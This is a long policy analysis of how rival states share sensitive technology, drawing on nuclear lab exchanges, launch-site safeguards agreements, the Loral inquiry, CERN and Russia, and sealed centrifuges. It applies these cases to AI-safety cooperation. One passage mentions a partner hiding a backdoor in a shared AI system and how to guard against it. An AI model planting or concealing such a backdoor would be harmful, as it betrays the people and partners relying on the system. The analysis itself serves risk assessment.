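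The main project, a June 1998 demonstration near Beijing, showed how to protect and keep track of nuclear material in a vault. China supplied the building, the material and the instruments that measured it without damaging it. The United States supplied security sensors, a computer to control entry and alarms, and software for measurement and accounting. Chinese instruments took the readings and American software helped process them, so each side depended on something the other had made.

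The United States refused several Chinese requests:

- In the early 1980s Chinese specialists asked for help with permissive action links. Energy officials said that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty forbade it. Harold Agnew, the former Los Alamos director who passed on the request, thought this very short-sighted.
- In 1994 Chinese weapons scientists asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for a 1990 American visit to their own test site at Lop Nur. The Department of Energy did not approve the visit.
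- Chinese scientists also wanted to work on making the weapons themselves safer. American scientists suspected that an accidental explosion at one point in a Chinese warhead could set off a nuclear blast. To help fix such a fault, they would have had to discuss warhead design.

The refusal to share permissive action links is the hardest to justify, since the United States had already given early versions to the Soviet Union. Withholding them may also have achieved little, because by 1994 Los Alamos scientists thought that China might have obtained help from Russia. The second step of the procedure therefore has to count other suppliers.

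China also held back data. In 1996 American scientists proposed that both countries analyse seismic signals from mining, so that monitors of the nuclear test ban would not mistake a mine blast for a bomb. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run and analysed China's nuclear tests, declined because it feared that the data could help others work out the size of past explosions. A seismologist who knows how the local rock carries a shock can estimate a test's power more accurately from old recordings. China had been less careful in 1982, when it let Agnew walk through the tunnels at Lop Nur. He took home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyse, because scientists there wanted to know how the ground affected seismic signals.

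Choosing partners involved a similar trade-off. A civilian institute has less use for weapons knowledge, but it may have no influence over the military sites that pose the danger. The programme therefore included both the weapons academy and the civilian China Institute of Atomic Energy. According to Prindle, the American embassy valued a 1997 workshop on export controls because it offered the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear enterprises. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) proposes a comparable role for the American national laboratories in unofficial talks about AI, because technical experts can identify problems that diplomats may miss.

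Scientists who know each other well can also control more precisely how much detail they share. In a separate exchange on warhead safety between 1994 and 2005, American scientists reportedly told their Russian colleagues when an approach would not work, without saying what they had done themselves. Such warnings still reveal something, since they leave fewer approaches to try, but much less than a drawing would.

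Tight limits can weaken ties between the two sides' scientists. Hecker complains that his laboratory lost its close ties with Chinese weapons scientists because it could not follow up the research they had discussed. He had wanted to begin with ordinary science and build enough trust for work on weapons safety. The programme ended before anyone could test this idea, after the Cox Committee, a congressional investigation, alleged Chinese nuclear espionage. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* maintains that the programme had elaborate controls from the start. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reports that the physicist Hui Zhang later proposed resuming the exchanges, starting with less sensitive work that would benefit both countries.

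### How four areas of AI safety compare

Bucknall and colleagues apply the same kind of reasoning to technical research on AI safety. They ask whether cooperation in a given area could:

- advance the most capable AI systems in the world, including their dangerous abilities;
- improve a rival's strategic AI capabilities relative to the leader's;
- expose other sensitive information about nationally important technology;
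- give a partner the opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in a shared system.

They then rate four areas of research. Verification means checking claims about AI systems or the computers that run them. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations test what a system can do and how safe it is.

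| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

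Protocols get the lowest ratings because the partners mostly write down what they both already know and never need access to each other's AI systems. The main danger is political, since states and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own industries.

Verification is also a good subject for joint research, because it usually confirms a claim about a system without improving it. The partners can agree in advance to check only certain properties. The risk of revealing too much is higher for mechanisms built into chips, since designing them may require detailed knowledge of each side's hardware. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against backdoors by developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

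Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has many uses. A partner could use computers meant for safety research to build something harmful, and connecting a shared system to national ones could reveal how the national ones work. But a shared system also makes it easier to notice if a rival is using it to catch up.

The risk of joint AI evaluations depends on what they test. To test whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, the testers need specialist knowledge that a government may not want to share. A test for false or biased answers avoids this problem. Joint testing may also give a partner privileged access to the model.

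The rating for the risk that verification exposes secrets looks too low. Bucknall and colleagues reason that the partners can keep sensitive facts out of the claims they check. But the Chinese test institute refused to share mining data, which contained no weapons secrets, because a rival could combine the data with recordings it already had. Similarly, if a rival has years of records of an AI data centre's electricity use, a joint experiment that shows how power use relates to computing work could help the rival reconstruct what the site did in the past. Where a rival may hold such records, "moderate" would be a safer rating.

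The ratings also cover only the risks, and Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits of each area to later research. A government still has to work out which kind of cooperation would prevent the most harm. Protocols are the safest topic in the table, but they may not prevent many accidents if they only record what both sides already do.

### When safety knowledge is also capability knowledge

One objection to cooperation on AI safety is that knowledge that makes a system safer can also make it more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and developers train it to produce more like the ones they prefer. This can make the model both less harmful and more useful. Testing raises the same problem. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its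 performance on many tasks. Evaluators use such prompts to measure the most a model can do, but a rival could use them to get more out of its own models. Better safety can also allow a developer to release a system sooner.

Nuclear weapons show how hard it can be to separate safety work from work that makes weapons more capable. In October 1994 Chinese scientists told Hecker and his colleagues that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. China carried out a test that same week. According to Hui Zhang's later research, that test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads, which eventually allowed China to put several on one missile. But China said that a test in July 1996 had demonstrated explosives that are less likely to go off by accident, which was a real safety improvement. A visitor who heard only that the tests were for safety could not have known which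 of them would lead to more advanced warheads.

Supporters of cooperation can reply that the partners should choose narrower topics. A method for confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model probably does not improve the model. Partners can also build shared software for running tests without exchanging their best ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Bucknall and colleagues add that some of the gains would be small, because plenty of research software already exists and developers who want better models have more direct ways to get them.

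Another reply is that if sharing saves both sides the same number of months, the leader keeps its lead. This addresses the fear of falling behind, but both sides would still reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Bucknall and colleagues accept that this could be a reason not to do some research, even alone.

The case for sharing only narrower topics is the most convincing, but this would exclude some of the knowledge that could do most to make a rival's systems safer. In the early 1960s, American officials could explain how a lock on a nuclear weapon worked without explaining how to build the weapon. A better form of RLHF improves both safety and performance, so a developer has to decide whether the accidents that sharing it would prevent justify saving a rival months of work.

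## Choosing the site, the rules of access and the terms of exit

Once two rival states have agreed on what to share, they must choose a site. That choice largely determines who controls access, whose courts can prosecute theft and who is left with the equipment if the partnership breaks down.

### Host territory, neutral territory and divided sites

Joint facilities often stand on one partner's territory, because that partner already has a suitable airfield, launch pad or laboratory. The host's police control the outer gate, and the host's law covers crimes, customs and accidents unless the agreement makes an exception. The guest can keep legal ownership of its equipment under a contract, but if the partnership breaks down, the host controls the site where the equipment is held. Germany got its prototypes home from Lipetsk in 1933 because the Soviet side had agreed to terms for the departure.

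The site may also belong to a third state that brings no secrets of its own. In the 1990s Russia planned to launch an American-built satellite on its Proton rocket from Kazakhstan's Baikonur Cosmodrome, so all three governments signed the *Agreement on Technological Safeguards Associated with the Launch of the INMARSAT-3 Satellite* (1994). Russia and the United States used it to protect their technology from each other. Kazakhstan mostly had to let the cargo through and help with the monitoring.

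Neither rival can simply seize the other's equipment if the site is on neutral territory. But the neutral state still controls its border, and some organisation has to run the site and issue the passes. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory on the Swiss-French border, comes close to this arrangement. Its member states decide whom it works with, so Swiss neutrality did not keep Russian institutes in CERN after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Rivals who want neutral ground should therefore examine who votes on the governing body.

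At a divided site, each partner owns and guards a section, and the partners meet in joint rooms or at a connecting hatch. The agreement can apply each owner's law inside its section. On land, this is only a concession by the host, whose soldiers could still walk in. The International Space Station is a purer example of a divided site because no state owns the space it flies through, so it has no host.

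| | Host's territory | Neutral territory | Divided site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls entry | The host, except in zones it hands to the guest | The organisation that runs the site, and the neutral state at its border | Each partner in its own section, both in the joint rooms |
| Whose law applies | The host's, with agreed exceptions | The neutral state's, minus any immunities it grants | Each owner's in its own section, if the agreement provides for it |
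| Who keeps the equipment after a break | The owner on paper, the host in practice | The owner, unless it has built the item into a shared machine | Each partner keeps its section, which may not work alone |

If only one partner brings something secret, and only for a few weeks at a time, a closed zone on the host's territory is probably enough. Rivals who both bring secrets have more reason to pay for a divided site. Neutral territory helps most when neither government will send its experts to the other's country, but the neutral host may also want to learn something.

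### The Alcântara agreement, clause by clause

Brazil's Alcântara launch site lies close to the equator, where the Earth's rotation adds the most to a rocket's speed. Many satellites contain American parts, so few customers could use the site without American consent. The usual solution is a technology safeguards agreement, a treaty that specifies who may approach, handle and recover one state's equipment on another's territory. The Brazilian government says that such an agreement is mandatory for launching anything with American components from Alcântara, and that China, Russia and India use the same format.

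Brazil and the United States signed a first version of the agreement in April 2000. SpaceNews reports that the Brazilian Senate refused to ratify it because it would have restricted Brazilian officials' access to American vehicles and equipment at Brazil's own spaceport. The governments signed a new version in March 2019, which entered into force on 16 December, according to the U.S. State Department's *Nonproliferation* (2019).

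The *Acordo sobre Salvaguardas Tecnológicas* (2019), whose official Portuguese text appears in the Diário do Senado Federal, has broad definitions in Article II. Protected technical data include spoken information if it is not public and is needed to design, build, operate or repair the equipment. The rules apply from the first technical discussion until the last equipment, document or piece of debris has been returned to its country of origin, so even an informal conversation months before a launch can break the agreement.

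Article II also divides the site into restricted and controlled areas. The governments jointly designate the restricted areas, where Brazil may admit only people the United States has authorised. Brazil alone designates the controlled areas, which are open to people authorised by Brazil, the United States or another country involved in the launch, but the Americans can always watch and accompany their equipment there.

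The UK government's *Agreement on Technology Safeguards associated with United States Participation in Space Launches* (2020) has almost the same definitions as Brazil's agreement, but it calls the inner zone a "segregated area". Brasil de Fato says that Brazil used "restricted area" instead to deflect criticism about lost autonomy. The change of name did not give Brazil more control than Britain has. According to the UK government, a controlled area could cover most of a spaceport, but the inner zone is much smaller and counts as segregated only while American technology is there for a launch. A host can accept a temporary zone more easily than a permanent foreign enclave.

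Under Article VI of the agreement, the United States normally tells Brazil when it authorises someone to enter a restricted area, and the two governments consult if Brazil objects. The article gives Brazil no veto, although Brazil controls immigration and could presumably stop a person at the airport. Marcos Pontes, the Brazilian minister who defended the agreement before Congress, described a stronger power in a presentation, saying that Brazil could approve the list of staff (Pontes 2019).

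The United States, or an American company it authorises, issues the badges for the restricted areas. American officials may inspect American equipment at any time without warning, and may watch both kinds of area by closed-circuit television. While the Americans assemble or test a vehicle, Brazilian staff may enter only with an American escort or American permission. Only the Americans may fuel and test American vehicles. Police and firefighters can enter in an emergency, under arrangements the two governments agree beforehand. This exception is necessary because people could die if a fire engine had to wait for an escort, but it is also the easiest pretext for getting inside.

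**Sealed transport.** At Baikonur, the aircraft carrying the American satellite was to pass through customs without inspection, and officials could see only the flight manifest. Article VII gives Brazilian officials more information, through a written declaration of what each sealed container holds, and lets them ask the Americans to open a container in front of them. They may not examine the contents technically, film them or copy them. Brazil can therefore confirm that a container holds a satellite while learning little about how the satellite works. However, the text does not require the officials to be ordinary customs officers, and a rocket engineer would learn much more from looking inside.

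Article V bars the Americans from helping Brazilians design, build, operate or repair the protected equipment without American authorisation. As the host, Brazil can still learn whether a vehicle carries radioactive or otherwise dangerous material, what basic orbit the spacecraft will follow and, in general terms, what the spacecraft does. A host needs at least this much information to protect people on the ground and to know what it is helping to launch.

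If a launch fails, Article VIII lets the Americans join the search for debris. When necessary, Brazil must provide a storage site with the same entry rules as a restricted area. Brazilians who find a piece must return it without studying or photographing it. The two governments can agree to an exception, particularly to protect public health, safety or the environment, but Americans must supervise the examination. The Baikonur agreement had no such exception, even though a rocket that falls near a village may spread toxic fuel.

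The ban on photographs is probably the hardest rule to enforce. Nobody can easily tell whether a soldier photographed a circuit board before handing it over, or whether a missing board burned up or ended up in a laboratory. If the two sides agreed on an inventory of the most sensitive parts before launch, the owner could at least tell which ones had not come back.

Article IV of the agreement with Brazil lets the United States suspend or revoke its export licences if it concludes that someone may have broken the rules. Brazil must not oppose a revocation and must help return the equipment. Brazil can also revoke its own licences. Disputes about the agreement go to diplomatic talks, not to a court. The main penalty is therefore losing future launches, which will not deter a host that has already learned what it wanted.

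A guest that controls an essential technology can use an access agreement to shape the host's wider policy as well as to guard equipment. Under Article III, Brazil may not launch for a country under United Nations sanctions, or spend its launch income on the most capable class of rockets covered by the Missile Technology Control Regime, an international arrangement that restricts missile exports. Such conditions help explain why Brazilian critics objected to more than the physical security measures.

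Rivals would need stronger protection for the host than Alcântara offers, because the host would have secrets of its own. The Baikonur agreement is a better model. American guards controlled access to the satellite, and foreigners near the Proton rocket needed a Russian escort. Neither side could ask for data on the design of the other's hardware.

### How an accident inquiry got around the access rules

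Escorts and sealed crates protect secrets contained in an object, but they are much less effective when experts meet to discuss why something failed, as American and Chinese engineers did in 1996.

On 15 February 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral, crashed soon after lift-off. Insurers of another satellite due to fly on the same type of rocket wanted outsiders to review China's investigation. Loral had its own reason to help, because its Mabuhay satellite was also booked on a Long March 3B, according to the U.S. House Select Committee's *Technical Aspects of Technology Transfer During the Loral Failure Investigation*.

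A Loral vice-president, Wah Lim, chaired what became the Independent Review Committee. According to the U.S. House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC* (1999), Lim recruited four senior engineers from Loral, two from its competitor Hughes and one from Daimler-Benz Aerospace, as well as retired experts from other organisations. They met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto, California, and in Beijing. The Chinese side presented design details of the rocket's inertial measurement unit, which senses the rocket's motion so that the guidance system can steer it. The committee then reviewed the Chinese analysis of what had gone wrong.

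American law treats technical help with a foreign rocket as an export, so the helper may need a licence even if no hardware changes hands. According to the contents of the committee's chapter on GovInfo, the report was delivered to China before a Defense Department analyst discovered the review. By then, an escort or a customs officer could not have stopped the report from getting there.

Congress set up a House select committee under Representative Christopher Cox in June 1998 to investigate, and the committee released a declassified version of its report in May 1999. The committee relied partly on a team from several government agencies, which concluded that the review might have helped China find the cause of the failure sooner. The team thought the advice could also reinforce Chinese design and testing practices and make the rockets more reliable. Its greatest technical concern was that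 Chinese engineers had seen Western methods of diagnosing failures, which they could apply to all their rockets and missiles.

The last finding is close to tacit knowledge. An experienced investigator who asks whether anyone has tested a particular component tells the other side where to look, even if he never explains how to build a better one. Engineers in a missile programme can use the same way of investigating faults long after the original fault has been repaired.

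In May 1998 Loral defended itself by saying that the Chinese had investigated the crash themselves and traced it to a defective solder joint. It said that its committee had only reviewed their work, as the insurers required, and had not told them how to fix the rocket. It conceded that the report had reached the Chinese before the company consulted the State Department. This defence answers the charge that Loral handed over missile designs, but not the concern about diagnostic methods, because reviewing someone's analysis can teach them to do it better.

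Hughes had also investigated earlier Long March failures. The Commerce Department approved the release of data to China after the loss of the Apstar 2 satellite in 1995, according to the committee's contents list for that chapter, on GovInfo, so Hughes could say that part of the government had agreed. A licence gives a company legal cover, but it does not stop a leak if the office that issues it does not recognise the military value of the information. Congress moved control over satellite licences back to the State Department in March 1999.

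The Congressional Research Service (2003) reports that Loral agreed in 2002 to a civil settlement with a $20 million fine. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to a $32 million penalty in early 2003. Lockheed Martin had settled for $13 million in 2000. These agreements show that the government thought it had serious export cases, but not how much China learned.

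China's published rebuttal, reproduced by FAS (1999), disputes the claim that American experts led the Chinese to the key cause. *The Cox Committee Report*, an assessment published at Stanford, criticised the committee's language and some of its conclusions. Politics also affected the argument. Lamb (2019) examines the launch failures alongside "Chinagate", the scandal over alleged Chinese money in American elections, and the "Blue Team", a loose group of China hawks in Washington.

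The record after the crash fits both accounts. The Chinese launch company revised its findings on the cause after the review, which suggests that the outside experts may have made a difference. China then reported 28 successful launches in a row by October 2003. But after failed satellite launches in 1992, 1995 and 1996, it would have had good reason to improve its testing without foreign advice. Classified American studies reportedly found that the exchanges had harmed national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The public evidence supports the narrower claim that the review could have saved Chinese engineers time and improved their methods.

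The ordinary access rules were meant to protect satellites, so they suited the Intelsat inquiry badly. An earlier *Memorandum of Agreement on Satellite Technology Safeguards*, for the Asiasat and Aussat satellites, controlled access to American spacecraft and data about them. Chinese technicians were not supposed to see inside a satellite. In the Intelsat inquiry, they showed a Chinese guidance unit to foreign experts and listened to the response. The meetings also took place far from the launch pad, and insurers who had no part in guarding the satellite wanted the results.

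The 1994 Baikonur agreement banned the Russians from seeking American data that they could use to modify their rocket. It also required both governments, after an accident, to provide the information needed to find the cause, as far as security permitted. The Alcântara agreement commits its two signatory governments to license companies to supply such information, within similar limits, but does not oblige the companies to supply it. Neither agreement specifies who may sit on a review panel or what an insurer may read.

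Partners could settle these points before the first launch. The host would investigate its own machine and present the evidence to an outside panel, with a licensing official in the room. The panel would say only whether it accepted the explanation, and the insurers would receive that answer without the working papers. If the panel rejected the explanation, the host would know to look again, but it would learn less than if the panel discussed where to look. Insurers might charge more because they could not examine the basis for the verdict, and the partners should count that as a cost of secrecy.

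### Joining two systems without opening them

Partners can also reduce what they need to discuss by agreeing on an interface, the set of measurements and procedures that lets two systems connect. Each side can then change the inside of its own system as long as the connection still works.

The Apollo-Soyuz mission of July 1975 joined an American spacecraft to a Soviet one. The two craft had different docking equipment, so engineers agreed on the shape and behaviour of a common docking mechanism, and each country built its own version. Apollo used almost pure oxygen at about a third of normal atmospheric pressure, while Soyuz used a nitrogen and oxygen mixture at about normal pressure. The Americans therefore supplied a docking module that served as an airlock, and the Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz so that the crews could pass between the craft more quickly.

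The two sides could build the connection without explaining how their engines or computers worked, but they could not keep everything private. American astronauts would enter Soyuz, so NASA wanted to understand why three cosmonauts had died in one in 1971. A partner will let the other side keep a system's workings secret only if it has good reason to think the system won't kill its people.

For an unmanned satellite, the list of necessary facts can be shorter. Under the Baikonur agreement, the American company could disclose only public information and a specified set of interface data, which included the satellite's size, weight, centre of gravity, power needs, radio frequencies, propellant requirements, target orbit and sequence of flight events. The Russians could ask the American government for more if a successful launch depended on it. They tested their satellite adaptor away from the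 building that housed the satellite.

The rocket's builders also need to know how the satellite will shake during launch, because violent vibration could damage either vehicle. The satellite maker can give them a reduced mechanical model, which reproduces the satellite's behaviour at the point of connection without describing its full structure. A simple example shows how this hides the interior. Suppose a satellite behaves like one spring with a stiffness of 200 newtons per millimetre. Inside it there could be two springs joined end to end, with stiffnesses of 300 and 600:

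1/300 + 1/600 = 1/200

Two springs of 400 each would give the same result:

1/400 + 1/400 = 1/200

The rocket engineer can use the figure of 200 but cannot tell which pair of springs produced it. A real model contains many more numbers, so it reveals more about how the satellite's mass and stiffness affect its motion. FAS records that China made the same general point in its rebuttal of the Cox report, arguing that the reduced model could not be used to reconstruct the satellite's real structure. China was defending itself against accusations of technology theft, but the mathematics supports this argument. The risk grows if the host keeps asking for more detailed models or can combine them with drawings from elsewhere.

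The International Space Station applies the same idea to a permanent site. Under the 1998 agreement, each partner keeps jurisdiction over the sections it registers and over its own nationals. Partners normally share freely the data needed to connect the sections and keep them safe, but they can impose tighter controls on sensitive design and manufacturing data. This lets American and Russian crews live on one station without their governments sharing everything about how they built it.

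However, a partner may know a module in detail without owning it. Zarya, the station's first module, belongs to the United States, which funded its construction, but a Russian company built it. A partner can leave the agreement with a year's notice, but physically separating its section would be difficult. The Russian section provides much of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, and draws some of its electricity from American solar panels.

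### How CERN left Russia but kept working with Dubna

CERN had a simpler legal way out because it could decline to renew its agreement with Russia without proving that Russia had broken a rule. Their cooperation dates from 1967, and World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024) reports that the most recent agreement, from 2019, was due to run until 30 November 2024. CERN (2023) explains that such agreements normally last five years and renew automatically unless one side gives written notice at least six months before they expire.

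CERN's Council voted in June 2022 to end cooperation with Russia and Belarus, and confirmed the decision in December 2023. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reports that Russian scientists who held passes in the spring and summer of 2022 could keep working there until the agreement expired, but that CERN issued no new passes to people from Russian or Belarusian institutions. Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024, and with Russia on 30 November.

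The gradual exit gave research teams time to find replacements and scientists time to find other employers. The Moscow Times (2024) reported in September that the decision would affect fewer than 500 scientists, while around 90 had moved to other laboratories and could continue. By late November, fewer than 350 scientists still belonged to Russian institutes, according to blue News' *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024). CERN based the ban on a scientist's institute, so a Russian national who joined a university elsewhere could stay.

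Giving long notice was humane to individuals who had not started the war, but it would be risky at a secret laboratory, because someone who knows his access will end in two years can spend that time copying what he can. CERN could take its time because it was responding to an invasion rather than a leak, and its work is mostly open science. A site with sensitive systems would need to close them as soon as a partner gave notice, even if staff could finish their ordinary work.

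Ending CERN's agreement with Russia did not automatically exclude scientists from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow. The institute is an international organisation with 16 member countries and its own agreement with CERN, as Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* explains. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion, including several hundred from Dubna.

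CERN restricted its relationship with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna. Meduza reports that each organisation lost its observer status at the other, and that they cancelled joint conferences and kept each other's scientists off their committees. But the CERN Council chose not to end the agreement with JINR. According to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, JINR still participates in CERN's work, and the restrictions of March 2022 remain in place. CERN's broader agreement with Russia has ended.

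Supporters of the distinction can argue that an international institute should not lose its scientific ties because of its host country's actions. Critics think the exception defeats the purpose of the break. A column in To Vima alleges that Dubna has close ties to Russian arms manufacturers and the security service, but it relies on unnamed sources and does not show that secrets passed through CERN. Whether or not the allegation is true, the exception lets a Russian scientist employed by Dubna continue while excluding a colleague in the same field at a Russian state institute.

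### A checklist for leaks and withdrawal

A host and guest should agree on the following checks before they begin, while neither suspects the other of anything in particular.

To detect a leak:

- Record what each side can already do, so that a later improvement has a baseline.
- Check entry logs, escorts and container seals against the work that actually took place.
- Record technical questions and advice, including those exchanged in hotels, at conferences and in meetings with insurers.
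- Keep a numbered inventory of sensitive parts and account for each one after a failed test or launch.
- Name one official in each government who must approve accident reports before they leave the review team.
- Investigate sudden changes in a partner's designs or methods, but look for other suppliers and independent work before accusing it of theft.

To prepare for withdrawal:

- Set the notice period. The Baikonur agreement allows any party to leave after three months, and the Alcântara agreement requires a year.
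- Allow immediate suspension of access to sensitive areas if waiting for the notice period would be dangerous.
- Decide when the site will stop issuing passes and when existing passes will expire.
- List who owns each item, who will remove it and what the partners will destroy on the spot.
- State which secrecy and return duties continue after the agreement ends. Both launch agreements keep such duties in force.
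- Check every organisation with a separate agreement, and decide whether staff who change employer may stay.
- Arrange for the remaining partner to get enough information to run or shut down the site safely.

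## Letting a partner use a machine it may not open

The American satellite at Baikonur needed guarding for only a few weeks, but a uranium enrichment plant may hold its supplier's machines for twenty years. The customer's staff work beside them every day, so escorts and sealed crates are not enough. Some suppliers instead provide the machines as sealed black-box equipment, which the customer may use but not open. The best-known example is the gas centrifuge. A country that learns to build one can make both fuel for power stations and material for bombs.

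### How a sealed enrichment plant works

Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that splits most readily. According to NTI, an American nonproliferation organisation, power stations typically use fuel with 3 to 5%, and weapons need far more. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 gathers near the wall, leaving the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant joins many of them in cascades, where the enriched gas from one stage feeds the next.

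Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU). Producing a kilogram of 4% enriched uranium takes nearly 6 SWU if the waste still contains 0.25% uranium-235. Zhang (2015), in *China's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, puts the output of a sixth-generation Russian centrifuge at about 2.5 SWU a year. A plant producing 500,000 SWU a year would need about 200,000 of these centrifuges.

The principle of the centrifuge is public. NRC's *Appendix B to Part 110*, the US nuclear regulator's list of centrifuge parts that need an export licence, describes a thin-walled cylinder that stands upright in a vacuum and spins with a rim speed of about 300 metres a second or more. The secrets are in how to make a cylinder that survives that speed. A builder must know which material to use, how finely to balance the cylinder and how to shape the bearing underneath it, and must then repeat the work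 cheaply many thousands of times.

In the strictest arrangement, the supplier builds the machines in its own factory and ships them closed. Its technicians install, connect and start them. The customer provides the building, electricity, cooling and uranium, watches the flow of gas and collects the product. If one machine fails in a plant of 200,000, the operators can shut it off and leave it in place, because repairing it would gain them almost nothing. When enough machines have failed or grown old, the supplier's technicians bring new ones and take the old ones away. These visits may be infrequent, since one generation of Russian machines had a design life of 12.5 years but could run for nearly 25, according to Bukharin (2004) in *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex*.

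A seal can stop the customer from copying the machine, but not from misusing it. Bukharin reports that Russian-designed plants may be particularly vulnerable to misuse, because an operator can rearrange the cascades fairly easily by changing the valves. The plant could then make highly enriched uranium without anyone opening a centrifuge. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore want to enter the hall, look at the equipment and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium, so the supplier has to protect its design from them as well.

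### How A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs to Pakistan

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, the founders of the European enrichment company Urenco, were allies who wanted to develop centrifuges together, and they did not hide their machines from each other. Their ministers agreed on a joint company in March 1969, and WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, says that one partner bought land for a pilot plant at Almelo, in the Netherlands, the next day. The German pilot plant went there too, for political reasons, which helps explain why an employee of a Dutch contractor could later get access to German designs.

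That employee was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. According to an extract from David Albright's book on him, published by Simon & Schuster, Khan started work in May 1972 at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering consultancy. FDO belonged to a major contractor of Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch partner in Urenco. A few months earlier, Pakistan had lost a war with India and had lost the territory that became Bangladesh.

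FDO helped to work out how to manufacture centrifuges, so its files held much of the information needed to build one. By most accounts Khan also visited the plant at Almelo, and in late 1974 he spent about two weeks there helping to translate German documents on a more advanced machine. Translating required him to read the design closely, and taking notes would not have looked suspicious.

The Dutch government investigated what Khan had learned, but published much less than it found. The radio programme *Argos* obtained the findings of a secret 1979 inquiry, according to a press notice kept by Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a Dutch archive on nuclear power. The investigators had concluded that Khan was able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge held at FDO, probably including knowledge of the 4M, a machine that was very advanced for its time. Until then the usual view was that he had stolen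 outdated designs. Parliament received a heavily censored version, which Kernenergie in Nederland quotes as finding no conclusive proof that he had deliberately taken secret data or passed it on.

Both findings can be true, since the first is about opportunity and the second about proof. The machines found later are better evidence than either. In the Los Angeles Times article *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*, diplomats say that inspectors saw two types of centrifuge equipment in Libya, both clearly taken from the designs of Urenco's Dutch and German branches.

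While Khan was still in the Netherlands, a colleague, the photographer Frits Veerman, became suspicious and reported him. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work in 1975, but nobody arrested him, and at the end of that year he left for Pakistan. Ruud Lubbers, a Dutch minister at the time and later prime minister, said decades later that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan alone so that it could watch him. If Lubbers was right, some officials had understood the warning but misjudged how much Khan could still do.

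Khan wrote from Pakistan to a former colleague to ask for details of some centrifuge components, which suggests that his documents had gaps he needed people to fill. According to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison over two such letters, but an appeals court acquitted him on a technicality. The group says he later visited the Netherlands several times, at least once with the approval of the head of the Dutch security service.

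He also needed parts. Arms Control Wonk (2006), a blog on nuclear weapons policy, reports that Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman, was accused of sending Pakistan goods that matched the specifications for the bottom bearing of a Urenco machine. Slebos was acquitted because the government had not promptly told him that the sale was illegal.

In 2004 Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* reports that Libya ordered parts for 10,000 machines of a type derived from Urenco's second generation. Inspectors found that Iran had about 920 machines of a simpler type.

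Khan, a contractor's employee, took the knowledge to a state outside Urenco, and it spread from there to several more. None of the three Urenco partners had betrayed the others. Sealing the centrifuges at Almelo would not have stopped Khan, because his firm helped design how they were made.

### Selling machines to a competitor in France and a plant to the United States

By the early 2000s, the French nuclear company Areva needed to replace an old enrichment plant that used a lot of electricity. According to a report by the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, Areva got the more efficient technology from its European competitor, Urenco. Urenco put its centrifuge design and manufacturing into a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and Areva bought half of it under an agreement of November 2003. Areva announced that both owners would get their centrifuges only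 through ETC and would keep competing to sell enriched uranium.

Although Areva owned half of the manufacturer, it could not look inside the machines in its own plant. Senior Urenco officials said in December 2005 that the plant would be a "black box" with a new, more powerful centrifuge, and that Areva would have no access to individual components or design information, according to an article from the trade newsletter *NuclearFuel* that the French campaign group Sortir du nucléaire reposted. Keeping the designers in one company meant Areva could profit from the technology without its plant staff learning it.

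The governments added a treaty because a company's promise does not bind a state. According to the copy on the website of the US regulator, the NRC, the treaty defines centrifuge technology to include information and know-how as well as equipment and components. An ETC technician therefore has to respect the treaty when explaining a fault to a French operator, just as when handing over a part.

Urenco, a foreign company, used a similar arrangement for the plant it opened in New Mexico in 2010. Urenco operates the plant, and the Washington Institute's *An "Enrichment Consortium" Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* says that Americans there have no access to the technology.

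France and the United States are an easy test of sealing. Both are allies of Urenco's founders, and both had nuclear weapons long before they bought its machines, so they had no military need to break a seal. Doing so would also have lost them a good supplier.

### Did China learn from the Russian centrifuges?

Russia also sold centrifuges to China, a more demanding customer. Its nuclear industry badly needed money after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in December 1992 Russia agreed to build an enrichment plant in China. Bukharin puts the price of the first plant, near Hanzhong, at about $150 million. As part of the deal, China agreed to buy Russian reactors. The first section of the plant opened in 1997, and Russia later supplied more centrifuges to Hanzhong and Lanzhou.

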